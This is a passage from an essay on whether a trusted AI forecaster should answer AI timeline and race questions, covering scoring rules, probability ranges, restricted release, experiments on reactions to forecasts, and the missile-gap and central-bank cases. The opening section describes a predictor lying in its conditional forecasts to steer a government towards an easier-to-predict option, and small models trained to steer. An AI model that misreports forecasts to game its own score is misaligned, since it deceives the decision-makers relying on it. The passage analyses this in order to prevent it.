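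### Keeping conditional forecasts honest

If the predictor gains from being accurate, it can use conditional forecasts to steer the choice. Suppose a government is deciding between a pause in 2028 and one in 2029, and wants the date that gives a safety project the better chance of success. The true chances are 50 per cent for 2028 and 25 per cent for 2029. If the predictor reports both honestly, the government picks 2028 and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.25. If the predictor reports 20 per cent for 2028 instead, the government picks 2029, which is easier to predict, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because nobody tries a pause in 2028. (The probabilities are from an example that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010, which was not about AI.)

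Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, even when the condition blocks every route. There are several remedies, but most of them suit AI policy badly:

- The government could choose partly at random, so that the predictor might have to answer for any of its forecasts. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that the decision-maker must then sometimes take an option that the forecasts show to be worse. Few governments would time a pause by lottery.
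- It could reward the predictor according to how well the decision turned out. This aligns their interests, but the government has to write its preferences down as a formula, and the predictor acquires a stake in what happens. Scientist AI is meant to avoid exactly that.
- It could correct the score for how unpredictable the outcome was. For a yes-or-no outcome, the correction that Boeken and colleagues describe needs at least two observations of each option, whereas a pause in 2028 can happen only once.

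*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes a more promising remedy that uses two or more predictors. Each predictor's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the government towards an easier question improves every predictor's accuracy equally, so it no longer raises the score of the predictor that does it.

In the example, suppose one predictor honestly reports 50 per cent for 2028 and the other dishonestly reports 20. The government uses the more favourable forecast for each date and picks 2028. The dishonest predictor's expected error is 0.34 and the honest one's is 0.25, so the dishonest one loses 0.09 and the honest one gains 0.09. If both report 20 per cent, either can gain 0.09 by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium of this arrangement, the decision-maker takes the option it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities.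 No other symmetric scoring method can guarantee this.

Hudson also trained small models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, designed to give the models an incentive to steer. Without joint scoring, the models became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took but less accurate across all eight actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

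The proofs assume that all the predictors know the same true probabilities, which two machines built by rival states might not. A predictor also has little reason to be careful about options that the decision-maker will not take, although a legislature comparing thresholds would want every figure to be right. Vague options also let a predictor steer the decision again. Hudson's example is a professor who asks about nearby restaurants without specifying the dishes, which allows a predictor to influence what he orders. "A pause in 2028" likewise leaves open which laboratories must stop and who inspects them. More detailed options reduce this problem, and Hudson shows how to search a long list by repeatedly halving it, so that 1,000 detailed policies need only about ten comparisons.

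Scientist AI should not need joint scoring if its training works as intended. But Hudson lists ways steering could arise anyway, including economic competition that favours some predictors over others. A government that bought forecasts from whichever company had the best record might create such competition without meaning to. Joint scoring also deals only with the predictor's honesty, so a rival can still react dangerously to an honest conditional forecast.

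### A range instead of a number

Heitzig proposes that the predictor report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule. If a reader adopts any part of the set and acts on it, the event's resulting probability must lie in the set. Each value in the set must also be one that could result from a reader acting this way. The predictor reports the smallest set that meets both requirements, so it has no choice in the answer. To find the set, it starts with the event's probability if it gives no answer, works out what the probability would be if it announced that, adds the result, and continues until it finds no new values. If the announcement doesn't affect the event, the set contains only the ordinary single forecast.

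In the founder example, the calculation starts from the baseline of 0.40 and moves to 0.31, then 0.27, and on towards 0.10, the lowest self-consistent value. The smallest set covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out the other two self-consistent values, 0.80 and 0.90, because the calculation never reaches them from the baseline. Heitzig also describes an even-handed version, which must include the baseline and every self-consistent value, so it gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90. The predictor has no discretion once someone has chosen a version, but that choice determines whether the founder hears that her startup could well succeed.

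A range as wide as 10 to 90 per cent for the chance of a short timeline may be worthless to a regulator. Suppose a regulator faces the losses in the pause example, has no estimate of its own, and wants to limit how much it could lose by choosing wrongly. Given that range, pausing could be at most 28 worse than continuing, and continuing could be at most 68 worse than pausing, so the regulator pauses. With no information at all, those figures would be 40 and 80, and it would still pause.

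Heitzig's figures also suggest that a wide range can have nearly the same effect as a refusal. The founder's chance of success is about 0.41 when she hears the whole range and 0.40 after a refusal. The difference is small partly because Heitzig assumes that ambiguity pulls the outcome back towards the baseline.

A narrower range can be as useful as a number. Suppose exaggerated rumours have put the baseline at 60 per cent for the rival whose chance of success is 0.2 + 0.5*p* after an announcement of *p*. If announcing a range never provokes a stronger reaction than announcing some value within it, Heitzig's rule for intervals gives 40 to 60 per cent, from the self-consistent answer to the baseline. A government that would restrict chip exports at anything above one third can act on that range as confidently as on the figure of 40. If it would restrict them only above one half, the range isn't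 enough to decide. A regulator could always act on the top of the range, as Heitzig suggests for a guardrail, but it would then treat "10 to 90 per cent" as a forecast of 90, and much of the announcement's influence on the outcome would return.

A wide range also means that the outcome depends heavily on what people believe, because ordinary uncertainty about the world does not widen the range. If two laboratories learned that racing and restraint were both self-consistent, they would know that an agreement between them could hold. They could not learn this from a single number or a refusal. The predictor would have to list the self-consistent values, because an interval alone does not show which values inside it are self-consistent.

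### Forecasting the inputs

The predictor could also limit itself to what goes into AI development, such as the supply of chips or the efficiency of algorithms, and leave people to work out the timeline themselves. This loosely resembles another design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, in which a machine can choose only from a short list of answers its operators consider safe. They recommend asking it questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on whether people know it. A question about world chip production next year comes closer to this than one about who will win a race, although a forecast of a shortage could still cause hoarding.

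They also warn that answers which are harmless separately may be dangerous together, and forecasts of inputs are easy to combine. Suppose the predictor says that the computation used in the largest training runs will grow fourfold each year and that algorithms will become three times as efficient each year. Effective computation then grows twelvefold a year. Readers who think dangerous AI needs 100, 10,000 or a million times today's level would conclude that it will arrive in about 1.9, 3.7 or 5.6 years, respectively. The predictor has withheld only how much computation is needed, which may well be what these readers disagree about most. If it supplied that too, they would all arrive at the same date, and it would in effect have answered the timeline question.

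Input-only answers remove one source of distortion, the single figure that everyone knows everyone else has seen. Rivals would react to different dates, so their mistakes would be less alike. But most of the influence would remain and would be harder to trace. Operators might be able to estimate how investors would react to "60 per cent by 2028", but they would have much more trouble estimating how thousands of readers would turn a chip forecast into a date, and the Scaffold might classify each input answer as harmless. Input-only answers would also favour readers who are already well informed. Laboratories would probably draw better conclusions than legislatures, because they know from their own experiments how capability grows with computation.

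Forecasting inputs works best for compute thresholds. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 2.1 years. A legislature can use this to decide how often to revise its threshold, but not where to set it initially. For race questions, forecasts of inputs are either too general to help, such as a figure for the whole industry's chips, or too close to the answer the predictor refuses to give, such as a figure for laboratory B's chips, which would largely show who is ahead.

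### Who hears the answer, and when

The predictor could instead give a full forecast but restrict who hears it. A government that is not in the race can still use a confidential forecast to make its decision, and the forecast does not distort the behavior of rivals and investors as long as it stays secret.

How long a secret forecast stays secret depends on how many people know it. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others, the chance of a leak within a year is 11 per cent with 10 people and 45 per cent with 50. A leak could do more harm than publication, because some rivals would get the forecast before others and outsiders could not easily confirm that it was genuine.

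Acting on the answer may also reveal it. In the pause example, the government pauses only if it hears "short", so anyone who knows that it consulted the predictor can infer the answer from the pause. Confidentiality then delays the distortion but does not prevent it. The delay is still useful if the pause binds the laboratories that would otherwise have raced. If the delay prevented half of the distortion, the level of distortion at which refusal becomes better would double, from about 55 to about 111. The delay would help much less with laboratories abroad, which the pause does not bind. A compute threshold reveals less about the answer, because a legislature weighs many other considerations when it sets the number.

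The predictor could give its answer to the government at once and to everyone else after a fixed delay. Outsiders could then check both the predictor's accuracy and what the government did with the answer, which might help keep rivals' trust. The delay should not depend on the answer, or readers would treat a long delay as bad news.

Making the asker wait as well is harder to justify. After six months, a forecast that laboratory A is three months ahead is of little use for racing, but also for coordination. For timeline questions, waiting uses up time the government needs. In Gan's scenario, the regulator had at most 13 months to spare, and a six-month delay would use nearly half of them.

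Releasing the answer to all the rivals at once prevents any one of them from gaining a private advantage. If only the laboratories and their governments receive it, investors cannot react to it until it leaks. But in the earlier example of two bitter rivals, telling both would be fairer but carried a 30 per cent risk of disaster, compared with 20 per cent for secretly telling one.

But agreements need shared knowledge. Laboratory A will be more willing to slow down if it hears that Laboratory B would follow, and more willing still if it knows that B has heard the same about A. A confidential answer to one laboratory cannot provide that shared knowledge.

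Even simultaneous access would not be fully equal. Someone has to decide who counts as a rival, and a laboratory or state that is left out has less reason to trust the predictor. A laboratory could also change its plans within days of receiving an answer, while a legislature might need months.

### The partial answers compared

A predictor can combine these approaches. It could confidentially give a legislature conditional forecasts for several thresholds, which would provide most of what the legislature needs and reveal very little to its rivals. The legislature would lose little by not having a full public forecast, but a great deal if the predictor refused to answer at all. Partial answers are least useful for coordination between laboratories, because the laboratories need information about one another and all of them have to hear it.

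| Partial answer | Compute threshold | Timing of a pause | Coordination between laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual question | Shows what a threshold would miss if nobody reacted to the forecast | Works well as a warning | Ignores the fact that the rival has read the answer |
| Conditional forecasts | Compare the possible thresholds directly | Compare the possible dates, but rivals' reactions need conditions of their own | Can show whether B would stop if A did, though both may react to the answer |
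| Set of probabilities | Often close to a single number, if the announcement has little effect | Useful only if the whole range favours the same choice | Can show that both racing and restraint could last, but not which will happen |
| Inputs only | Show how often to revise the threshold, but not where to set it | Leave the government to work out the date, probably less well than the laboratories | Too general to help, unless they amount to a race forecast |
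| Restricted release | A confidential answer keeps most of its value, and the law reveals little of it | A confidential answer works until the pause reveals it | Needs simultaneous release, which can raise the risk in a close and hostile race |

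## Experiments on how people react to forecasts

The calculations so far have assumed that a government pauses when it hears that timelines are short, that backers pay once a rival's success looks likely, and that a laboratory cuts its safety testing when it learns that it is behind. Experimenters can measure such reactions by giving randomly chosen groups different forecasts and comparing what each group does. Most of their experiments on AI have tested members of the public, who don't train models or decide when to pause.

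### A date for losing your job

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults for *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs in many professions, from software engineering to nursing. The date given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and a control group read no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about job loss, and said whether they supported policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

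The date made almost no difference. In general, shorter timelines increased neither concern about job loss nor support for the policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were modestly more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were much the same. Menon's university gives more detail in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Readers of the forecasts expected automation somewhat sooner, and only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. (This does not prove that 2060 alarmed people more than 2026 did. Two nearly equal effects can fall on either side of the line for statistical significance.)

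If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. A comparison between two such groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, or about 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. A large effect of the date is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

Respondents may not have believed the early dates. Someone who expects a machine to do her job in 2050, and gives the experts' forecast of 2026 a tenth of the weight, moves only to about 2048. According to UC Merced, Menon and Zhang think the 2060 forecast may have raised worry because it seemed more credible. Or respondents may have believed the dates and seen no reason to change their minds about retraining or a basic income. Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so their result fits both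 explanations. People would by definition believe a trusted predictor, so its forecast might have far more effect than the experts' did, but it would not change the minds of people who already believe the dates and are indifferent to them.

Public opinion has also had time to change. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average American worker sees a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. A forecast of early automation would surprise such a worker less, though they might find it easier to believe.

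Other messages about AI may have more effect. Brodeur concluded from an online experiment on AI and energy use that environmental framing can do a good deal to shape public narratives about AI. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a registered trial at Cornell University that would show each of 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, one about technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated one. It measures support for AI regulation and whether people sign up to improve their skills, which is closer to a real decision. The registry listed no results in late October 2026. The videos give no date for AI's possible effects on jobs, so the trial would provide little evidence on timeline questions.

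### When a forecast changes what people do

Election forecasts have changed behaviour in experiments, perhaps because voters have something to decide. *Projecting Confidence* (2020), by Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, compared presenting a forecast as a candidate's expected vote share with presenting it as her probability of winning. The two numbers can look very different for the same race. A candidate with an expected share of 52 per cent, and a standard error of 2 points, has about an 84 per cent chance of winning.

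People who saw probabilities were more certain about who would win. Westwood and colleagues also ran a game in which voting cost money and players gained if their side won. Players voted less often when the probabilities were lopsided, whereas forecasts of vote share had no detectable effect. The "reversion" model assumes this kind of behaviour, with supporters of a sure winner staying at home.

The format of a forecast matters for Scientist AI because its Predictor returns probabilities. Suppose laboratory A has an expected lead of two months, with a standard error of 2.4 months, which gives it about an 80 per cent chance of finishing first. If directors read numbers as these voters did, they would think the race more settled if they were told "80 per cent" than if they were told "two months, give or take 2.4". Releasing the expected lead and its standard error might reduce this distortion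 without withholding anything.

But one vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter loses little by staying at home. A laboratory's board knows that its decision matters and has staff to explain what 80 per cent means. The experiments show that a probability can change people's behaviour when they have little to lose by acting on it, but not how much it would do so when they have a lot to lose.

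### Telling people about an arms race

Experiments on race messages have mostly measured opinions. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, describes one in which every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. One urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all.

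Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect. It produced a 27 per cent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI even if that makes an arms race worse. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect, possibly because respondents already weakly agreed with it. Zhang and Dafoe tested three articles against two policy statements, which gave them six chances to find an effect, so one positive result is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test. The result is also odd because Hawking's version of the warning had no clear effect.

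The control group also read that a race was beginning, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of first hearing about one. No participants were told who was ahead. The chapter does show what some people believed without a trusted answer. Each respondent rated one country's AI research. Of those asked about the United States, 46 per cent rated its research above average or best in the world, and 52 per cent of those asked about China said the same. Yet 34 per cent of presenters at a leading AI conference in 2017 had an American affiliation, against 23 per cent with a Chinese one. A predictor that refused race questions would leave such impressions uncorrected, and *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* warns that exaggerating China's capability could worsen tensions.

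In a much smaller pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, about half of 42 people from a LessWrong channel on Telegram imagined being president of the United States when a Chinese AI began to improve itself rapidly. The president's advisers unanimously recommended a military strike, and 38 per cent of these participants (about eight people) authorised it. This group also gave higher estimates of future cooperation than people who had not read the scenario. For example, they put the chance of a robust mutual pause within 100 years at 19 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the other group. Such a small sample is weak evidence of how presidents would act, but it suggests that alarming race news could make both conflict and cooperation seem more plausible.

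### Playing the race for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines a situation closer to that of rival laboratories. It analyses the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average.

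The company in front at the end won 100 units, while a single round earned at most 2.4, and a tie split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 60 per cent chance of a setback.

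Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would take fewer risks when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that a separate test of players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was that players responded to the rival's last move. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, that raises the chance of Unsafe from 50 to about 65 per cent.

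The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with odds of choosing Unsafe that were about a quarter lower in the fullest analysis. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a version that left out players' first-round choices. The fullest analysis also implies that players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were ahead. Players could only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival, so their position also reflected their earlier choices. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe these findings as associations, not causal effects.

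If laboratories behaved like these players, the most dangerous answer to a race question might be that a rival is cutting its safety testing, rather than that the rival is ahead. For the same reason, news that a rival is keeping to its safety measures might do some good. A ban on all race questions would block both answers.

The experiment cannot show whether a predictor's refusal to answer would make the race safer, because every player could see the rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk throughout. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas in most models of AI races a disaster harms everyone.

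### How much weight people give to an AI's advice

A forecast can change a decision only if the reader gives it enough weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested how people weigh advice on a much simpler question, whether the person in a picture was over or under 21. Participants received a recommendation from an AI model whose workings they did not know (the unknown "data-generating process", or DGP, of the title). The results suggest that people may not assign such advice a definite strength as evidence. Participants were not told whether they or the AI had been right, and as a group they showed no sign of learning over time.

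In the pause example, hearing "short" from a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time should multiply the odds of a short timeline by nine. A government that starts at 30 per cent can badly underrate the predictor and still make the right choice, because multiplying the odds by only 1.2 takes it past the one-third threshold for pausing. A government that starts at 10 per cent has to multiply the odds by at least 4.5. If it multiplies them by four, it continues, and the value of the answer falls from 3.6 to zero. Investors and rivals who take the announcement at face value would still react to it, so an underrated forecast could cause just as much distortion without improving the government's decision.

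A trusted predictor would have an advantage over the AI model in this experiment, since it would give a number and have a record that people could inspect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* proposes giving participants feedback in future experiments, which would show whether they learn how reliable an AI is. Participants would need many questions to learn this, because a forecaster who is right 80 per cent of the time could, with some luck, get about three wrong in 30, the same as expected from one who is right 90 per cent of the time.

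### What researchers know about officials

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested how the offices of American state legislators respond to messages about AI. They worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 offices. Some emails contained expert information, some told a story, and others only introduced the organisation. Expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, compared with the introduction alone. Offices responded equally to ethical and economic arguments, and those in states with less experience of AI policy responded more.

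These are relative increases, so a response rate of 10 per cent would have risen to 12.8 per cent with expert information. Engagement meant clicking on a fact sheet or story, or registering for or attending a webinar, according to The Living Library. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. The experiment suggests that race news can get a legislator's attention at least as well as neutral facts, but it did not measure whether anyone changed a view or a vote.

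Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 per cent. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the surveys, but Hatz and colleagues did not run an experiment and cannot rule out other causes. Perhaps officials respond more to a system they can try for themselves than to a date in a forecast. Across the two surveys, 52 per cent of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which might make them readier than most to rely on a trusted predictor.

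Researchers cannot safely fill the gap with results from the public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who knew more about AI, or who saw it as a high risk, were more supportive of regulating it. Officials may well differ from the public in both respects, so a minister and a voter who believed the same forecast might still favor different policies. Respondents also preferred international to national rules more strongly for military AI than for AI in the workplace and in policing, where the preference was modest, so people may react differently to a forecast about jobs than to one about an arms race.

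### The missing experiment on refusal

No published experiment appears to have tested how officials or laboratory staff respond to an AI forecast from a source with a proven record, or how anyone interprets a predictor's refusal to give one. An experimenter could test both with the pause example. Participants would play the regulator for real money, after a long series of practice questions with feedback so that they could learn how accurate the predictor was. They would state their own probability of a short timeline and then fall into one of four groups:

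- The predictor gives its probability.
- The predictor returns "noprediction", and participants know that it refuses every timeline question.
- The predictor returns "noprediction", and participants know that it refuses only when its forecast is alarming.
- Participants have no predictor for this question.

All four groups would then revise their estimates and decide whether to pause. In theory, a refusal under a blanket ban should leave estimates unchanged, while a refusal under the selective rule should raise them sharply. If selective refusals don't raise estimates as predicted, they conceal more than the theory implies, which would strengthen the case for the Scaffold's case-by-case rule. But if people become alarmed even when they know the predictor refuses everything, a blanket ban loses its main advantage.

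*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment that could be adapted to show where people turn after a refusal. In its City Manager Game, participants make a forecast and revise it after advice from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. In one part, they must enter a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. If the company's AI sometimes refused, an experimenter could count how many participants entered the code and check whether their forecasts improved.

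An experimenter could measure distortion by changing the race game to give one player a random head start. This would separate the effect of being behind from the effect of earlier choices. In some pairs both players would see each other's progress, in some only one would, and in some neither would. Comparing how often players chose Unsafe across these groups would test the race models' prediction that public knowledge can make a close race more dangerous.

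Recruiting officials would be the hardest part. Each of the four groups would need about 385 people, or some 1,540 in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent in the share who pause. Hatz and colleagues reached about 500 officials in each survey. A sample of 500 would leave 125 per group, enough to reliably detect only differences of at least about 18 percentage points. The boards of the leading laboratories have too few members for any such experiment, so the best evidence about them is what they did after past forecasts.

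## When public forecasts moved events, and when they did not

Governments, investors and companies have acted on influential forecasts, but the records of what they did rarely show what they would have done if the forecaster had kept quiet. These records are therefore weaker evidence about causes than the experiments, although they concern much bigger decisions.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

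In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and several weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) recounts that many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a dangerous and growing Soviet lead in ICBMs. American defence planners wanted to know how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have and by when, which was both a race question and a timeline question.

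The intelligence agencies' secret estimates were far too high. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives the main ones:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | Probably 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |

The agencies had forecast roughly ten times as many Soviet launchers for mid-1961 as they later found, and even the later figure was somewhat high. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960 and never had more than the United States during the supposed gap.

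The analysts had little evidence about Soviet missile production, and they reasoned that a lack of evidence for deployed missiles did not mean there were none. They also relied on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had a motive to exaggerate. He boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. According to a history by two CIA analysts, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the agency accepted as fact in a June 1959 paper the Soviet claim to be mass-producing ICBMs. The designers of Scientist AI intend contextualization to prevent this kind of mistake by recording only that Khrushchev made the claim.

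The early estimates also gave the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build rather than the number it probably would. Defence Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that the agencies had begun estimating probable numbers. By then, politicians had spent two years comparing a possible Soviet force with a planned American one.

After Sputnik, the US government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, according to Bird and Bird. Opponents of President Eisenhower used leaked estimates against him, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Kennedy preferred the figures from the Air Force, which stood to gain from a bigger missile programme. It forecast about 200 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961, while the Army and Navy forecast about 50. State Department records show that early in Kennedy's presidency, a defence review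 proposed adding about $2 billion to the 1962 budget, more than half of it for strategic forces and continental air defence.

Better information then ended the controversy. In August 1960, the first fully successful American spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to their estimate in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), which the State Department later published. The Air Force dissented and still put the number of launchers at about 50.

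### What the correction changed

The correction did not cancel the American build-up. That same month the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, described the Soviet build-up as "deliberately paced, not a crash program" in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, but he still asked for 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched Polaris missiles by 1967. The United States had them by that year.

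The false forecasts may have created commitments that the truth came too late to undo, or they may never have mattered much. The CIA's history concludes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and attributes it to Sputnik and public comparisons with American plans. The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, since everyone could see Sputnik without reading a secret estimate. Congress and the armed forces also wanted a large missile force for their own reasons, and a Pentagon adviser later said that 1,000 missiles was chosen partly because it was a round number.

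Participants' memories don't settle the matter either. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled concluding within weeks of taking office in January 1961 that the missile gap favoured the United States, and said that his view matched the CIA's. But the CIA's history dates the agency's discovery of its error to mid-1961.

Better information probably helped McNamara resist demands for a larger force. The Air Force and Navy proposed forces that included 3,569 ICBMs and Polaris missiles by 1967, compared with 1,887 in his plan, and their proposals would have cost about $10 billion more over five years. He argued that the extra weapons would destroy few extra targets. He added that even if the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast proved right, the United States and the Soviet Union would each have about 850 ICBMs in mid-1964.

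A trusted predictor might have reduced the build-up further, even without changing the central forecast. In his 1967 speech on mutual deterrence, McNamara said that security depends on assuming a "worst plausible case". A government that does this buys enough weapons to match the top of the forecast range. In 1961 the top was 850 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1964, although the expected number in McNamara's memorandum was 200 to 400. Strong evidence that 850 was very unlikely would have weakened the case for buying so many missiles. McNamara came to believe that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans.

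He also recognised in 1961 that these forecasts were performative. He wrote that the size of the future Soviet force depended on decisions that the Soviet Union might not yet have made and that American decisions would influence.

### If the forecasters had refused

The forecasters would have preferred not to give numbers. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national estimates, drafted a note explaining that the evidence on deployment was too poor to support them. But the threat was so serious, he wrote, that "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers".

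If Kent's analysts had refused, defence planners would still have needed a figure, and the armed services had their own, the highest from the Air Force. For the public, the secrecy of the estimates was much like a refusal, and people heard leaks and Soviet boasts instead. The National Park Service notes that the government could not rebut the claims of a gap without revealing how it spied on the Soviet Union. It may not have had a conclusive rebuttal anyway, since Bird and Bird report that U-2 photographs never settled how many missiles were in place.

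British intelligence, working from very similar evidence, forecast the Soviet ICBM force more accurately than the American estimates did, though it did poorly on shorter-range missiles. An American working group concluded in April 1960 that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site, its test range. But neither ended the dispute over the missile gap. The episode is therefore good evidence for the value of a source that competing institutions trust, and for the distortion a bad forecast can cause.

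A true announcement can also provoke a reaction. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, described America's nuclear superiority to businessmen in Virginia, but Reeves notes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that the real audience was Khrushchev and other world leaders. The disclosure weakened Khrushchev's hand in the crisis over Berlin, but some historians think it also encouraged him to send missiles to Cuba in 1962 to offset the weakness it had exposed. If they are right, an accurate answer to a race question eased one crisis and contributed to a worse one. But Khrushchev also wanted to protect the Cuban government, so he might have sent the missiles anyway.

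### Central banks forecast what they control

Central banks are the closest example of an influential forecaster that does not abstain. They publish inflation and growth forecasts several times a year, knowing that these will affect wages, prices and investment.

The central banks of Norway and New Zealand publish the interest rates they expect to set and the inflation they expect at those rates. The Bank of England has usually assumed in its forecasts that its interest rate will follow the path financial markets expect. Both kinds of forecast are conditional, but each covers one policy path instead of several alternatives.

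A central bank that publishes its own interest rate path chooses among forecasts it could make come true, looking for one that should bring inflation back to its target once people believe it. Scientist AI's Scaffold would make a similar choice when several answers are self-consistent. But a central bank has a target, usually set by the government or legislature, and officials who must answer for missing it. Nobody has given a trusted predictor a target for the speed of AI development, and its designers do not want it to have one.

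Until February 1994, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, did not announce its interest-rate decisions when it made them. Investors worked them out from its trading in the money market, and banks employed specialists known as "Fed watchers" to do this. People still reacted to the decisions, but the secrecy gave an advantage to those who were good at guessing them. A laboratory with inside knowledge might gain a similar advantage if a predictor refused race questions.

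Economists Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber tested whether such forecasts change expectations by giving different information to nearly 20,000 Americans in a randomised experiment. Telling people the Federal Reserve's inflation target changed their expectations about as much as showing them its full policy statement, while a news article about the Fed's meeting had about half the effect. One clear number can therefore change the general public's expectations as much as a long explanation. This makes publication efficient, but it also means readers may ignore the conditions attached to a forecast.

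The effect on professional forecasters is harder to establish. In 2018 Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson reported that private forecasters tended to raise their growth forecasts after the Federal Reserve unexpectedly tightened policy. Since higher interest rates should reduce growth, the two economists inferred that forecasters had taken the decision as a sign that the central bank knew something good about the economy. Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson later proposed that the Federal Reserve and the forecasters were both responding to good economic news that had come out before the announcement. If economists can still disagree about this after hundreds of announcements, they are unlikely to isolate the effect of a single AI forecast.

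A forecaster that controls the outcome can still be wrong, and the public can still doubt it. In the early 2010s the Swedish central bank repeatedly forecast that it would raise its interest rate, but investors expected smaller rises, and in 2015 the bank cut the rate below zero. Investors could discount its forecasts because they had seen earlier ones fail. People can't learn this way from a forecast of who will win an AI race, although a predictor could build a record on other questions.

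In August 2013, the Bank of England promised not to consider raising interest rates at least until unemployment fell to 7 per cent. It expected the fall to take about three years, but it took less than one. The Bank could still keep its promise because it had tied it to the unemployment rate rather than a date. It then replaced the rule, and did not raise rates until 2017. AI policies that rely on triggers could run into the same problem if a trigger is met before the government has decided what to do next.

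Central banks have kept publishing forecasts despite worries, which Morris and Shin analysed, about a forecaster whom everyone follows. This is somewhat reassuring about answering timeline questions, where a forecaster can update its answer regularly and many readers can compare it with other evidence. It is less reassuring about race questions, because a central bank's readers are not usually trying to defeat one another.

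### *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*

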